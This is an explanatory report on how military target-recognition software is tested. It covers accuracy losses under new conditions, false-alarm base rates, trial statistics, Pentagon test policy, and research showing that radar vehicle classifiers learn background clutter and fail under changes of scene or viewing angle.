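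A medical example shows how far performance can fall. Browne and colleagues cite a 2021 study of breast cancer detection software whose performance fell from 93% to 70% when it moved from one hospital to another. Every factor the researchers had anticipated stayed the same, and Browne and colleagues attribute the fall to unexpected differences in lighting, patients and photographic procedure. If the percentages are accuracies, the error rate more than quadrupled, from 7% to 30%. Testing on a random split of the first hospital's images could not have revealed the drop.

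This hospital result can't predict how far accuracy would fall for tanks. Hospitals try to take their images in a standard way, whereas an enemy has no reason to keep conditions standard. Accuracy can also fall, though less sharply, without a change of place. *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Jatho and Kroll (2022) for the US Naval Institute, cites research in which image recognition models lost accuracy on new test images from the same kind of source as the old ones, while people did not.

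### Rare targets and false reports

Test sets also tend to contain a much higher proportion of targets than the countryside does. Suppose a region has 10,000 objects that the software might flag, and 10 of them are targets. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the software finds 9 targets and flags about 100 of the other 9,990 objects. If new conditions lower the detection rate to 60% and raise the false-alarm rate to 3%, it finds 6 targets and produces about 300 false alarms.

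The same rates look very different on a balanced test set, in which half of the 10,000 objects are targets.

| Objects | Detection / false-alarm rate | Targets found | False reports | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 targets in 10,000 | 90% / 1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 10 targets in 10,000 | 60% / 3% | 6 | about 300 | 2% |
| 5,000 targets in 10,000 | 90% / 1% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
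| 5,000 targets in 10,000 | 60% / 3% | 3,000 | 150 | 95% |

On the balanced set, the share of reports that are real falls only from 99% to 95%. But in the region with 10 targets, an analyst working at ten seconds per report would have taken 18 minutes to confirm 9 targets and now takes 51 minutes to confirm 6. A slightly higher false-alarm rate can therefore hurt an analyst's work more than a large drop in detection.

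For at least half of its reports to be real targets at the 90% detection rate, the software would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.1%. A test set with a few hundred pieces of clutter is much too small to show whether the rate is that low.

### What a small trial can show

If software completes n independent trials without failing, the 95% confidence upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Software that fails with probability p on each trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing all n without a failure, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be near 10%, and after 300 it could be near 1%. Showing a false-alarm rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent pieces of clutter without a false alarm.

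Independence matters here too. If a perfect score on 10,000 frames of five vehicles is worth only ten independent trials, the software could still fail about a quarter of the time on new vehicles of the same kind. (The shortcut gives 30%, but it is rough for such small numbers.)

Twenty-nine trials without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 10% at 95% confidence, but if the system fails once, testers need 46 trials. The result applies only to the conditions tested. Five vehicle types on four kinds of ground, in four kinds of weather and from three angles make 240 combinations. At 29 trials each, that is 6,960 trials, and no army will stage so many with real vehicles. Testers can run fewer if they assume, for example, that snow lowers accuracy by about the same amount for every vehicle, which may be reasonable but has to be checked.

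Retraining then partly resets the count. It changes the network's weights, so the old trials were trials of a different network.

### American test requirements

The US Air Force asked the National Academies to study how it tests AI. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the resulting report, found that the Air Force relied largely on ad hoc procedures and had no standard, repeatable process. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees tests of weapons under realistic conditions, had not yet published formal department-wide guidance on AI. However, the committee found that the projects it reviewed mostly followed sound commercial practice.

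A traditional weapon goes through developmental testing, which checks whether it works as designed, and then operational testing, which checks whether troops can use it in realistic conditions. The committee wanted AI testing to continue throughout a system's life, with instruments in fielded systems to log performance. It also recommended better data collection, independent "red teams" that try to break the software, and a senior official with authority over AI testing across the Air Force. At the time, nobody below the secretary and the service chiefs could make the necessary changes.

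The committee also reported that testers often don't know which requirements to test against, a problem that more staff would not solve. If a contract demands "90% detection" without specifying the vehicles, terrain and weather, the supplier can meet it by testing on a random split of its own footage. The National Academies expected tests on held-out data to catch some performance losses during development, and operational tests to find losses caused by the environment, which might then prompt retraining.

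The main policy for weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The original version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required senior officials to approve certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A revised version took effect on 25 January 2023 and created a working group to support these reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Under it, the operational test director evaluates whether weapons under the director's oversight have met rigorous standards in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. The aim is "sufficient confidence" that the testers have minimized the likelihood and consequences of failure. That phrase doesn't specify a number of trials, and much depends on what the testers accept as realistic.

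A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed to go through the senior review (Breaking Defense, 2023). Perhaps no proposal had the combination of autonomy and lethality that triggers a review, or perhaps officials had granted waivers, since the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the process for urgent military need. The weapons could still have been tested, because the review is separate from the tests.

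In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Tests of robustness in this sense would have to include unfamiliar vehicles and sites. On 24 July, several weeks before the update was due, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described it as still pending.

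KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarizes a survey of ten military AI projects that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published on 14 October 2026. Some of the projects identify targets automatically. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so these ten give only a rough picture. Officials on six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in an operational environment. Most teams had at least begun to follow the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, but four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles. The division that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. It is not a test office, but project officials told the auditors that they wanted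 more access to that kind of expertise.

How testing is organized may also change. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is supposed to lead to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that one task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. This would put testers close to the troops, as the National Academies' committee wanted. It would also let the organization that deploys a system judge whether it is ready.

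According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders wrote in October that the Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in quantity, but they gave no date for the start of operational testing. Combat supplies images from the right distribution, but people may already have died by the time the test result is known.

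### Stricter tests and the cost of delay

In 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, imagined a tank gunner who had to name 90% of the vehicles on a set of flash cards to qualify. He couldn't see an algorithm with the right training data doing worse. Navy commander Jatho and computer scientist Kroll used his remark to argue for stricter evidence. They argued that such success rates come from experiments of limited scope and don't show that a system is ready even for a trial deployment.

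Armies can test gunners with flash cards because they know from long experience that a gunner who can name a T-72 on a card can usually name a muddy one in a field. They have no such experience with a new network, so a score of 90% on the same cards is weaker evidence that it will recognize tanks in combat. Jatho and Kroll suggest using an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has a required property such as safety, as aviation and nuclear power do. They also want testers to evaluate the operator and the software together, since an operator under fire may accept whatever the software reports.

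In an example from Browne and colleagues, the Air Force reported in 2024 that AI software flying the experimental X-62 aircraft had fought roughly evenly against an experienced fighter pilot. The opposing aircraft continuously transmitted accurate data to the X-62 during those dogfights, so the software never had to do the hard part, which is finding the opponent. The Air Force's press release also claimed that neither person on board had touched the controls at any point in the flight, and the service corrected this after the officers asked about it. The officers argue against relying heavily on autonomous combat aircraft and chose a case that helps their argument, but the correction supports their account.

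Hegseth argued the opposite in a January 2026 speech, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo on counter-drone systems that he signed on 28 September applies this view by requiring commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and officials to grant interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Some details may have changed, because Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had issued a corrected copy.

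The argument about delay is serious. If drones kill one soldier a week whom a new defence would have saved, about 13 soldiers die during a three-month test. Whether the test saves more lives than that depends on the weapon. A jammer that reacts to a bird does little harm, but a false alarm can be deadly when it leads to a missile launch, as it did when the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado. Even the critics want to move quickly. Jatho and Kroll accept that the need for military AI is urgent, and the National Academies warned the Air Force against remaining "frozen in place" on testing.

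Some of the strictest tests are quick. Splitting existing footage by vehicle or site instead of at random requires another training run but no new flights, so a general could have the result within days. Interim approval can also make sense for recognition software if the approval lists the conditions that the tests covered. Under the September memo, services are to reuse one another's test results when commanders face the same threat, and to repeat a safety review only if a material change creates new risk. Moving software trained in a desert to a forest should count as a material change.

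When a system is approved on thin evidence, someone also has to keep measuring its performance after troops start using it. Three of the ten officials in the auditors' survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, according to KJZZ.

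## Recognising the background instead of the vehicle

Repeated footage from one site can train a network to recognize the site. If each type of vehicle stands on its own patch of ground, the network can tell the types apart by the ground alone, and a test on more images from the same range won't reveal this. Radar researchers have warned about this since 2004, and several have measured how much of a network's score comes from the ground.

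### How the shortcut forms

A shortcut is a cue that separates the classes in the training data but is not part of the object, so it fails elsewhere. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network trained on a hundred pictures of a tank on gravel and a hundred of a truck on a meadow. Although the pictures show both vehicles from many sides, the network is still likely to classify any vehicle on gravel as a tank.

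Training rewards recognising the background because the loss depends only on the network's answer, not on which pixels led to it. In an untrained network with ten classes, the confidence in the true class is about 0.1, so the slope of the loss for that class (confidence minus 1) is −0.9. If the texture of the grass has already raised the confidence to 0.95, the slope is only −0.05, so the image pushes the network one-eighteenth as strongly to learn anything about the vehicle. Ground texture is easy to learn first because it fills most of the image and tends to change less with viewing direction than the radar image of a tank does.

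The shortcut works as well in testing as in training when both use the original range. On a different front, the gravel may be missing or a truck may be parked on it, and then the cue points to the wrong class. The grass on a test range doesn't help distinguish a T-62 from a T-72 anywhere else, although some context is useful. For example, an analyst who sees track marks leading into a wood has good reason to look for a tank there.

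In an old story, an army trains a network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network does perfectly, but only by recognizing the weather, because the photographer took all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days. The details vary between tellings, and the story usually comes without a named researcher, dataset or report, so it is best treated as a legend. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites a documented case in ordinary photographs, in which a classifier used snowy backgrounds to tell wolves from huskies.

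### MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR

Most of the evidence on military vehicles comes from one radar dataset, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the 1990s. Its ten classes are the T-62 and T-72 tanks, four armoured vehicles (BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. The radar imaged the vehicles from all sides, and each image is 128 pixels square with the vehicle in the centre.

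In the standard test, a network trains on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees below the horizontal (the depression angle) and is tested on images taken at 15 degrees. Little else changes. According to the image counts listed by Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, the usual set contains only 14 individual vehicles. Eight of the ten classes have just one, so the training and test images for those classes show the same vehicle. Networks now score about 99% on this test.

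The images of a class often share one background too, according to Peng and colleagues. All the scenes are flat grassland, but Li and colleagues point out that the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect the radar echo. Nobody outside the original programme can fully trace how the classes came to have different backgrounds, because the relevant details of the data collection are not public.

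Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of SAR recognition studies still use MSTAR. They built a much larger dataset to replace it. Their contractor flew a drone-mounted radar around civilian vehicles of 40 types, including cars, buses and trucks, at four depression angles from 15 to 60 degrees. The vehicles stood in city, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare-soil scenes. Eight people took six months to collect the images, and 14 more spent about four months labelling them.

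In the dataset's standard test, networks train on a random 70% of the images and are tested on the other 30%. In its scene-change test, they train on the sandstone and bare soil images, which have few obstructions, and are tested on the city, factory and woodland images. The best of ten networks scored 96.4% on the standard test, but the ten scored only between 12.9% and 33.6% on the scene-change test.

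Using several scenes should make the ground a less reliable cue, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they rarely moved the vehicles, because of the time and cost. A car that stays in one place while the drone circles it has the same kerb, wall or tree beside it in many images. Splitting these images randomly between training and test sets causes the same leakage as splitting neighbouring video frames.

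The split may allow even closer matches between training and test images. The radar recorded each view in four polarizations, which are combinations of the orientations of the waves it sent and received. If the split assigned every image separately, the chance that the training set includes at least one of the other three images of the same view as a given test image is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%.

### Erasing the vehicle or the ground

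In *ATR of battlefield targets by SAR* (2004), Schumacher and Rosenbach compared recognition results on MSTAR with results on a dataset from the British company QinetiQ, whose images had stronger clutter and vehicles that were not centred. Schumacher published a second study with another colleague in 2005. According to Shaya's summary in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), both studies showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using clutter common to the training and test images, and the researchers warned against assuming that such scores would hold in real conditions.

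Later researchers tested neural networks for the same fault. In 2018 F. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on MSTAR clutter alone, with the vehicle and its shadow removed. It identified the removed vehicle correctly more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This shows that the clutter contains information about the vehicle's class, but a network trained on whole images might still not use it.

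Belloni and colleagues tested that possibility by training a network on whole images and then erasing parts of the test images. According to Peng and colleagues, erasing the background clutter cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as much as erasing the vehicle, which cut it to 27%.

The test probably exaggerates the network's reliance on grass, because a vehicle surrounded by blank pixels is also unlike anything in the training set. Peng and colleagues made a more realistic change by cutting each MSTAR vehicle and its shadow out of the test images and pasting them onto other ground recorded by the same radar. Six ordinary networks scored 96% to 98% on the original images and 48 to 73 percentage points lower on the altered ones. Pasting can leave unnatural edges around a vehicle, which may have caused part of the loss, but the result is close to what would happen if a unit drove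 the same tanks to another field.

Heiligers and Huizing examined a network with 97.6% accuracy by mapping which pixels most influenced its classifications. For six of the ten classes, it relied on clutter, the grass around the vehicle. Training on the vehicle alone still gave 97.2%, so the network had used the grass because it was in the images, even though high accuracy didn't require it.

### Dividing the score among the regions

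Erasing a single region doesn't measure its contribution well, because its effect depends on the other regions. A shadow may be of little use by itself but help to confirm the vehicle's shape. Li and colleagues therefore used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter, and the winnings are the network's raw score for the correct class.

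The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the image into the three regions, using masks computed from 3D models of the vehicles.
2. Make eight versions of the image, one for each combination of visible regions, and fill the hidden regions with faint random noise.
3. Run all eight through the network and record the raw score of the correct class, before the softmax.
4. Reveal the regions one at a time in each of the six possible orders. A region's Shapley value is the average amount that the score rises when that region appears.

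Suppose the eight scores are these:

| Visible regions | Raw score for the correct class |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Clutter | 3 |
| Vehicle | 4 |
| Shadow | 1 |
| Clutter and vehicle | 8 |
| Clutter and shadow | 3 |
| Vehicle and shadow | 6 |
| All three | 12 |

Clutter comes first in two of the six orders and adds 3 each time. When it comes second, it adds 8 − 4 = 4 after the vehicle and 3 − 1 = 2 after the shadow. In the remaining two orders it comes last and adds 12 − 6 = 6 each time. The average of 3, 3, 4, 2, 6 and 6 is 4, which is a third of the full score of 12. The same procedure gives 6 for the vehicle and 2 for the shadow, so the three values add up to the full score.

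For any set N of regions, where v(S) is the score with only the regions in S visible, the value of region i is:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The factorials count how many of the possible orders put exactly the regions in S before region i.

In the eight networks that Li and colleagues analyzed on MSTAR, background clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the score, and in four of them it accounted for more than the vehicle did. ConvNeXt-Tiny would have been chosen on test accuracy, which was the highest at 98.2%, but it also relied most on clutter, which accounted for 49.7% of its score, compared with 27.4% for the vehicle. In a small network designed for radar, clutter's share rose early in training, which is consistent with the ground being the easier cue.

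Li and colleagues then looked for what the networks were using in the clutter. One candidate was the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle, m_v, with that of its surroundings, m_c:

SCR = 20 log₁₀(m_v / m_c)

In MSTAR this ratio differs between classes but is nearly the same in each class's training and test images. To remove this cue, they drew a new ratio for each image at random from between 11 and 14 decibels and rescaled the clutter to match. To lower an image's ratio from 17 to 12 decibels, for example, they would multiply the clutter by 10^(5/20), or about 1.8.

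Clutter's share fell, so the ratio was part of the cause, but networks with many weights still relied on the clutter. Rescaling changes the grass's brightness but not its pattern, so Li and colleagues concluded that these networks had also learned the texture.

These percentages are shares of a raw score, not of accuracy, so a network with a 40% clutter share wouldn't necessarily lose 40% of its correct answers on new terrain. The percentages also depend on the noise used to fill the hidden regions and on the masks, which don't always fit the real radar image.

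### Shaya's tests on newer data

Shaya repeated the tests with ConvNeXt-Small, a newer network pretrained on photographs, and extended them to ATRNet-STAR. The work is a single-author preprint with public code. Shaya trained separate networks on three kinds of image: the whole image, the background with a blank square over the vehicle, and the vehicle with everything outside a square around it blanked out. Each network's test images were masked in the same way as its training images, so the blank areas were not new to it. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a foundation model for radar. The figures are average accuracies over three training runs.

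| Test | Network | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard | ConvNeXt | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% |
| MSTAR, standard | SARATR-X | 99.1% | 79.2% | not reported |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | ConvNeXt | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | SARATR-X | 91.3% | 67.5% | not reported |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | ConvNeXt | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% |
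| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | SARATR-X | 16.8% | 6.0% | 26.1% |

Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time on MSTAR and 2.5% of the time on ATRNet-STAR. On MSTAR, the background-only network classified almost three in four vehicles correctly from a 16-pixel-wide frame of clutter around the edge of the image. A small network without pretraining reached 40% accuracy from an 8-pixel-wide frame.

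Masking a vehicle can still leave clues about it, and Shaya guarded against two of them. If a program sets an image's contrast from its brightest pixels, which are usually on the vehicle, before covering the vehicle with a square, the grey level of the grass still reveals something about the vehicle. Shaya therefore set the contrast from the visible pixels alone. The square's position could also identify a vehicle in ATRNet-STAR, where vehicles are off-centre, but a network given only that position scored just 5.2%.

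The square covering the vehicle in ATRNet-STAR images may have left some clues visible. It was 80 pixels wide and the median vehicle box was 45 pixels, so it covered a typical car, but the end of a bus or a shadow might have stuck out. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a shadow is nearly four times as long as the vehicle is tall. The 63.3% may therefore be partly due to the vehicles themselves.

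The background helped recognition on the random split but harmed it in the new scenes. There, ConvNeXt classified 22.8% of whole images correctly, and 30.8% when it was trained and tested on the vehicle alone. Accuracy improved in all three kinds of scene. The background-only network scored 75.6% on held-out images from its training scenes but only 6.9% in the new ones. Liu and colleagues had suspected that background interference contributed to the low scores on this test, and Shaya's figures support that.

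But the background accounts for only part of the failure. With whole images, accuracy fell from 96.8% in the training scenes to 22.8% in new ones. With images cropped to the vehicle, which removed most of the background, it fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. Cropping therefore recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost.

The true effect of the background is probably larger, because the vehicle-only images still contained some of it. A 45-pixel box fills less than a third of an 80-pixel square, and the rest is still ground. The surroundings can also alter the image of the vehicle itself, which cropping cannot undo. Liu and colleagues describe buildings that hide vehicles in their radar shadow, and trees whose echoes overlap the vehicle's own.

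### A foundation model with the same weakness

SARATR-X seemed a good candidate for avoiding the shortcut. Its developers pretrained it on about 180,000 radar images by hiding parts of each image and training the model to fill them in, so it might be expected to have learned more about how vehicles look on radar than a network pretrained on photographs. *SARATR-X* (2024) reports that the model adapted well to a range of radar datasets.

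SARATR-X and ConvNeXt were almost equally accurate on whole images in the standard tests. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X was 5.9 points more accurate on MSTAR and 4.2 points more accurate on ATRNet-STAR, and it led in every training run. This shows that SARATR-X can extract more information about the class from the background when it has nothing else to use. Shaya concludes that it relies on the background more, but a model trained on whole images might use less of that information.

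The scene change gives slightly more direct evidence. Removing the background raised SARATR-X's accuracy by 9.3 points and ConvNeXt's by 8.0, but with three training runs this difference is too small to mean much. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden patches may have made SARATR-X good at modelling terrain, since most of a radar image is terrain, but has not tested this.

The comparison covers one foundation model and one way of adapting it. Shaya had to enlarge the images from 128 to 224 pixels for SARATR-X, and did not search for the best training settings for either network. The ranking in new scenes is also unstable. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, SARATR-X outperformed a ConvNeXt network, 19.5% to 16.5%. Pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem in either set of results.

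Shaya lists further limits. The networks used only the brightness of the radar echo and not its phase, although Liu and colleagues found that phase could help separate vehicles from clutter. Training on the random split used at most 800 images per class, which explains why ConvNeXt scored 90.8% there rather than the 96.0% that Liu and colleagues obtained. ATRNet-STAR also contains only radar images of civilian vehicles. The percentages can't be applied directly to a tank seen by a thermal camera, but a camera's training images can also link vehicles to backgrounds.

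### Attempts to remove the shortcut

The obvious remedy is to remove everything but the vehicle from the image, a step called segmentation. Peng and colleagues tested this on MSTAR with the ResNet18 network. With masks computed from 3D models, accuracy was 97.3%, and changing the ground made no difference because the masks had removed it. But making those masks requires knowing which vehicle is in the image, which is what the software is supposed to determine. With masks from an automatic method, accuracy was 95.2% on the original images and fell by 41 percentage points when the ground was changed.

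Segmentation can also serve as an extra training task, so that a network learns to outline the vehicle as well as name it. HDANet, an earlier network from the laboratory behind ATRNet-STAR, does this and also has a mechanism for focusing on the vehicle. It had the best score in the scene-change test, 33.6%, and scored 27.6% in woodland, where ConvNeXt scored 4.2%. This is the best evidence that any of these remedies works beyond MSTAR, although HDANet was still wrong about two-thirds of the time. On the random split, it scored 89.1%, about 7 points below ConvNeXt.

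Another approach is to change the backgrounds during training, so that the ground no longer predicts the class. Peng and colleagues made a copy of each training image in which the vehicle and shadow stayed the same but random noise or blank pixels replaced the clutter. Their method, contrastive feature alignment, runs the original and the copy through the network and compares the features, the numbers that the network computes just before it classifies the image. It then minimizes

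L = ½ (L_original + L_copy) + λD,

where the first two losses measure errors in classification and D measures how far the two sets of features differ. D gives extra weight to the features that change most when the clutter changes. The network can reduce D only by computing similar features for both images, which means relying on what they share, the vehicle and its shadow.

Before the new training, the six networks lost 48 to 73 points of accuracy on vehicles pasted onto unfamiliar real ground. Afterwards, five lost 0.5 to 4.8 points and the sixth lost none. Clutter's share of the score fell below 10% in all six. Accuracy on the original test images fell by at most 1.3 points. Training on the altered copies without the term D gave results a little over 4 points worse on new ground, so most of the improvement probably came from changing the backgrounds, which is easy to do.

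Even after the new training, the networks were sensitive to brightness. When Peng and colleagues lowered the signal-to-clutter ratio by 3 decibels, which makes the clutter about 40% brighter, three of the six lost between 17 and 22 points. The vehicles and the new ground all came from MSTAR, and the pasted vehicles had no real trees leaning over them. The method also needs a mask for every training image, though not for the images the trained network classifies in use.

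In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) drew a causal diagram in which a network's prediction depends on features of both the vehicle and the background, and tried to block the background's influence. They added a second network that weights each feature, and a second loss that measures classification errors after the weighting. These additions raised the accuracy of four networks by 0.9 to 5.8 points on MSTAR's standard test. They also helped one of the four at a steeper viewing angle and on other versions of the T-72.

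These gains are weak evidence that the networks stopped using the background. The second loss does not identify which features come from the background. On MSTAR, those features help predict the class, so it is unclear why training would suppress them. The second network also adds capacity, which might raise accuracy by itself. Dong and colleagues did not test their method on new backgrounds or measure its accuracy with the vehicle removed.

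Cropping tightly around the vehicle is the simplest remedy, and it gained Shaya's ConvNeXt 8 points in new scenes. But Shaya took the vehicles' positions from the dataset's labels. In the field, a detector would have to find the vehicles first, and changes of scene affect detectors too. The best detector in Liu and colleagues' scene-change test scored 37.2 mAP, down from 90.9 on the random split.

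Testing a network for this weakness is much easier than fixing it. Shaya recommends that anyone who reports a network's accuracy also report its accuracy with the vehicle removed and, separately, with the background removed. That takes two extra training runs and no new flights, so an army could require it from every supplier.

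## Changes of viewing angle, range and sensor

Even a network that ignores the background has to recognize vehicles whose images change when the sensor moves or a different sensor is used. Both changes occurred at once in Simpson's missile test. Researchers have measured their effects separately, mostly on radar images of civilian vehicles. In those tests, a large change of angle hurt recognition far more than a change of radar frequency.

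### How the angle changes the image

At a depression angle δ on level ground, the radar shadow of a vehicle of height h is h / tan δ long. Layover stretches the vehicle the other way. Radar positions each echo by its distance from the sensor, and the top of a vehicle is closer to the sensor than the base below it, so the top appears h × tan δ too near. For a vehicle 2.2 metres tall, about the height of a T-72:

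| Depression angle | Shadow | Layover |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 8.2 m | 0.6 m |
| 30° | 3.8 m | 1.3 m |
| 45° | 2.2 m | 2.2 m |
| 60° | 1.3 m | 3.8 m |

The bright reflections also come and go. In the standard model of scattering centres, which Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf set out, a small corner can reflect over a wide range of directions, but the echo from a straight edge of length L depends sharply on the angle θ by which it is turned away from the radar:

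echo ∝ sin(x) / x, where x = (2πL/λ) sin θ and λ is the wavelength

The echo first drops to zero when x = π, or sin θ = λ/(2L). At 3.1 centimetres, the wavelength of ATRNet-STAR's X-band radar, the echo from a one-metre edge drops to zero after a turn of 0.9 degrees.

A camera's viewing angle determines which faces of a target are visible. In a side view of a tank, modelled as a box 7 metres long, 3.5 wide and 2.2 high, the roof fills about 30% of the outline at a depression angle of 15 degrees and 73% at 60 degrees. The steeper view therefore shows much less of the road wheels and side skirts that a network may have learned to recognize.

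### The cost of an angle gap

In the same preprint as the background experiments, Shaya measured how accuracy depends on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. ATRNet-STAR has four depression angles, which gives 14 ways to train on some and leave out the rest. Shaya trained ConvNeXt three times on each combination and tested it at every angle left out. Each network trained on 230 images per vehicle type, however many angles they came from.

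Networks trained on images from a single viewing angle scored 83% to 89% on held-out images from that angle, though leakage between neighbouring views probably inflated these scores. Accuracy averaged 57% when the test angle differed from the training angle by 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Random guessing would give 2.5%.

The averages conceal large differences between angles, as the results for networks trained at a single angle show:

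| Trained at | Tested at 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | – | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | – | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | – |

A network trained at 45 degrees did better at 15 degrees than at 60, although 15 is twice as far from 45. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the dominant reflections all change fastest at steep angles, but has not tested this. The geometry supports the suggestion for layover but not for shadows. The shadow of the 2.2-metre-tall vehicle shrinks by 4.4 metres between 15 and 30 degrees, but by only 0.9 metres between 45 and 60. If the networks relied mainly on shadows, they should have more difficulty at shallow angles.

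Adding training angles did not help. At a 15-degree gap, networks trained on one, two and three angles averaged 57.9%, 57.5% and 56.3%. An extra angle sometimes did harm. Training at 30 degrees alone gave 71.0% at 45 degrees, but dividing the same number of images between 15 and 30 degrees gave 63.9%, since half of them now came from a less useful angle. An army can still benefit from flying a new angle, because doing so normally adds images and closes a gap in coverage. But the number of angles in a training set is not enough to show that the software can recognize targets from the missing ones.

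Collecting more images from the same angle also has limited value. Liu and colleagues trained ConvNeXt on all 24,361 of the dataset's 15-degree images, more than twice as many as Shaya used. It scored 63.2% at 30 degrees, 45.1% at 45 and 21.3% at 60. The comparison is rough because the training settings differed, but the extra images seem to have helped at 30 degrees and made no difference at 60.

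### When only some vehicles lack an angle

An army may have images of its own trucks from every angle but only one pass over a new enemy vehicle. To simulate this, Shaya divided the 40 vehicle types into four groups of ten and held back one group at a time. Each held-back type had 230 training images, all at one angle. Each of the other 30 types had 115 at that angle and 115 at a second angle, which was used for the test.

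| Training angle of the missing types → test angle | Accuracy if no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy on missing types if the other 30 do | Missing types' images given one of those 30 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

At a 45-degree gap, adding images of other vehicles cut accuracy on the missing ones from 22.4% to 9.0%. Every training image taken at 60 degrees showed one of the 30 well-covered types, so the network could lower its loss by treating the look of a steep image as evidence for those types and against the other ten. This shortcut is similar to recognising the grass.

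The errors fit this explanation. Of the 39 wrong names available for an image of a missing type, 30 belong to well-covered types, so random errors would fall on them 77% of the time. At the 45-degree gap, 98% of the errors fell on them (89.5 out of 91.0).

A project manager could easily overlook the damage, because the average score improves while the software gets worse at recognizing the vehicles the army knows least about. The well-covered types scored 68.6% at 60 degrees, which brings the average over all 40 types to about 54%, more than double the 22.4% when none of them had images at that angle.

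Shaya describes these errors as confident identifications, but that is an inference, because the experiment recorded only the name the network assigned, not its confidence. An operator would treat a wrong name assigned with a confidence of 0.95 very differently from one assigned with a confidence of 0.20.

### Turned and off-centre vehicles

Viewing direction depends on both depression angle and azimuth, which is the side of the vehicle facing the sensor. Liu and colleagues trained ten networks on a 60-degree range of azimuths and tested them on the other 300 degrees, keeping the scenes and depression angles the same. Accuracy ranged from 14.9% to 29.0%. ConvNeXt scored 21.1%, compared with 96.0% on the standard test. The training set was smaller than in the standard test but still had more than 18,000 images, about twice as many as Shaya's networks had.

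*On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* (Milligan, 2026) reports that a network's accuracy fell from 93% on MSTAR to 41% on ATRNet-STAR, where vehicles were rotated and shifted from the centre of the image. But the ATRNet-STAR results are for military vehicles such as the T-72 and BMP-2, and that dataset contains only civilian vehicles. The MSTAR results cover seven classes and the ATRNet-STAR results cover ten, supposedly from the same network, although a network trained on seven classes cannot output ten. Milligan calls the results preliminary and does not separate the effect of the shift from that of the rotation. Until these discrepancies are explained, the 41% should not be used to measure either effect.

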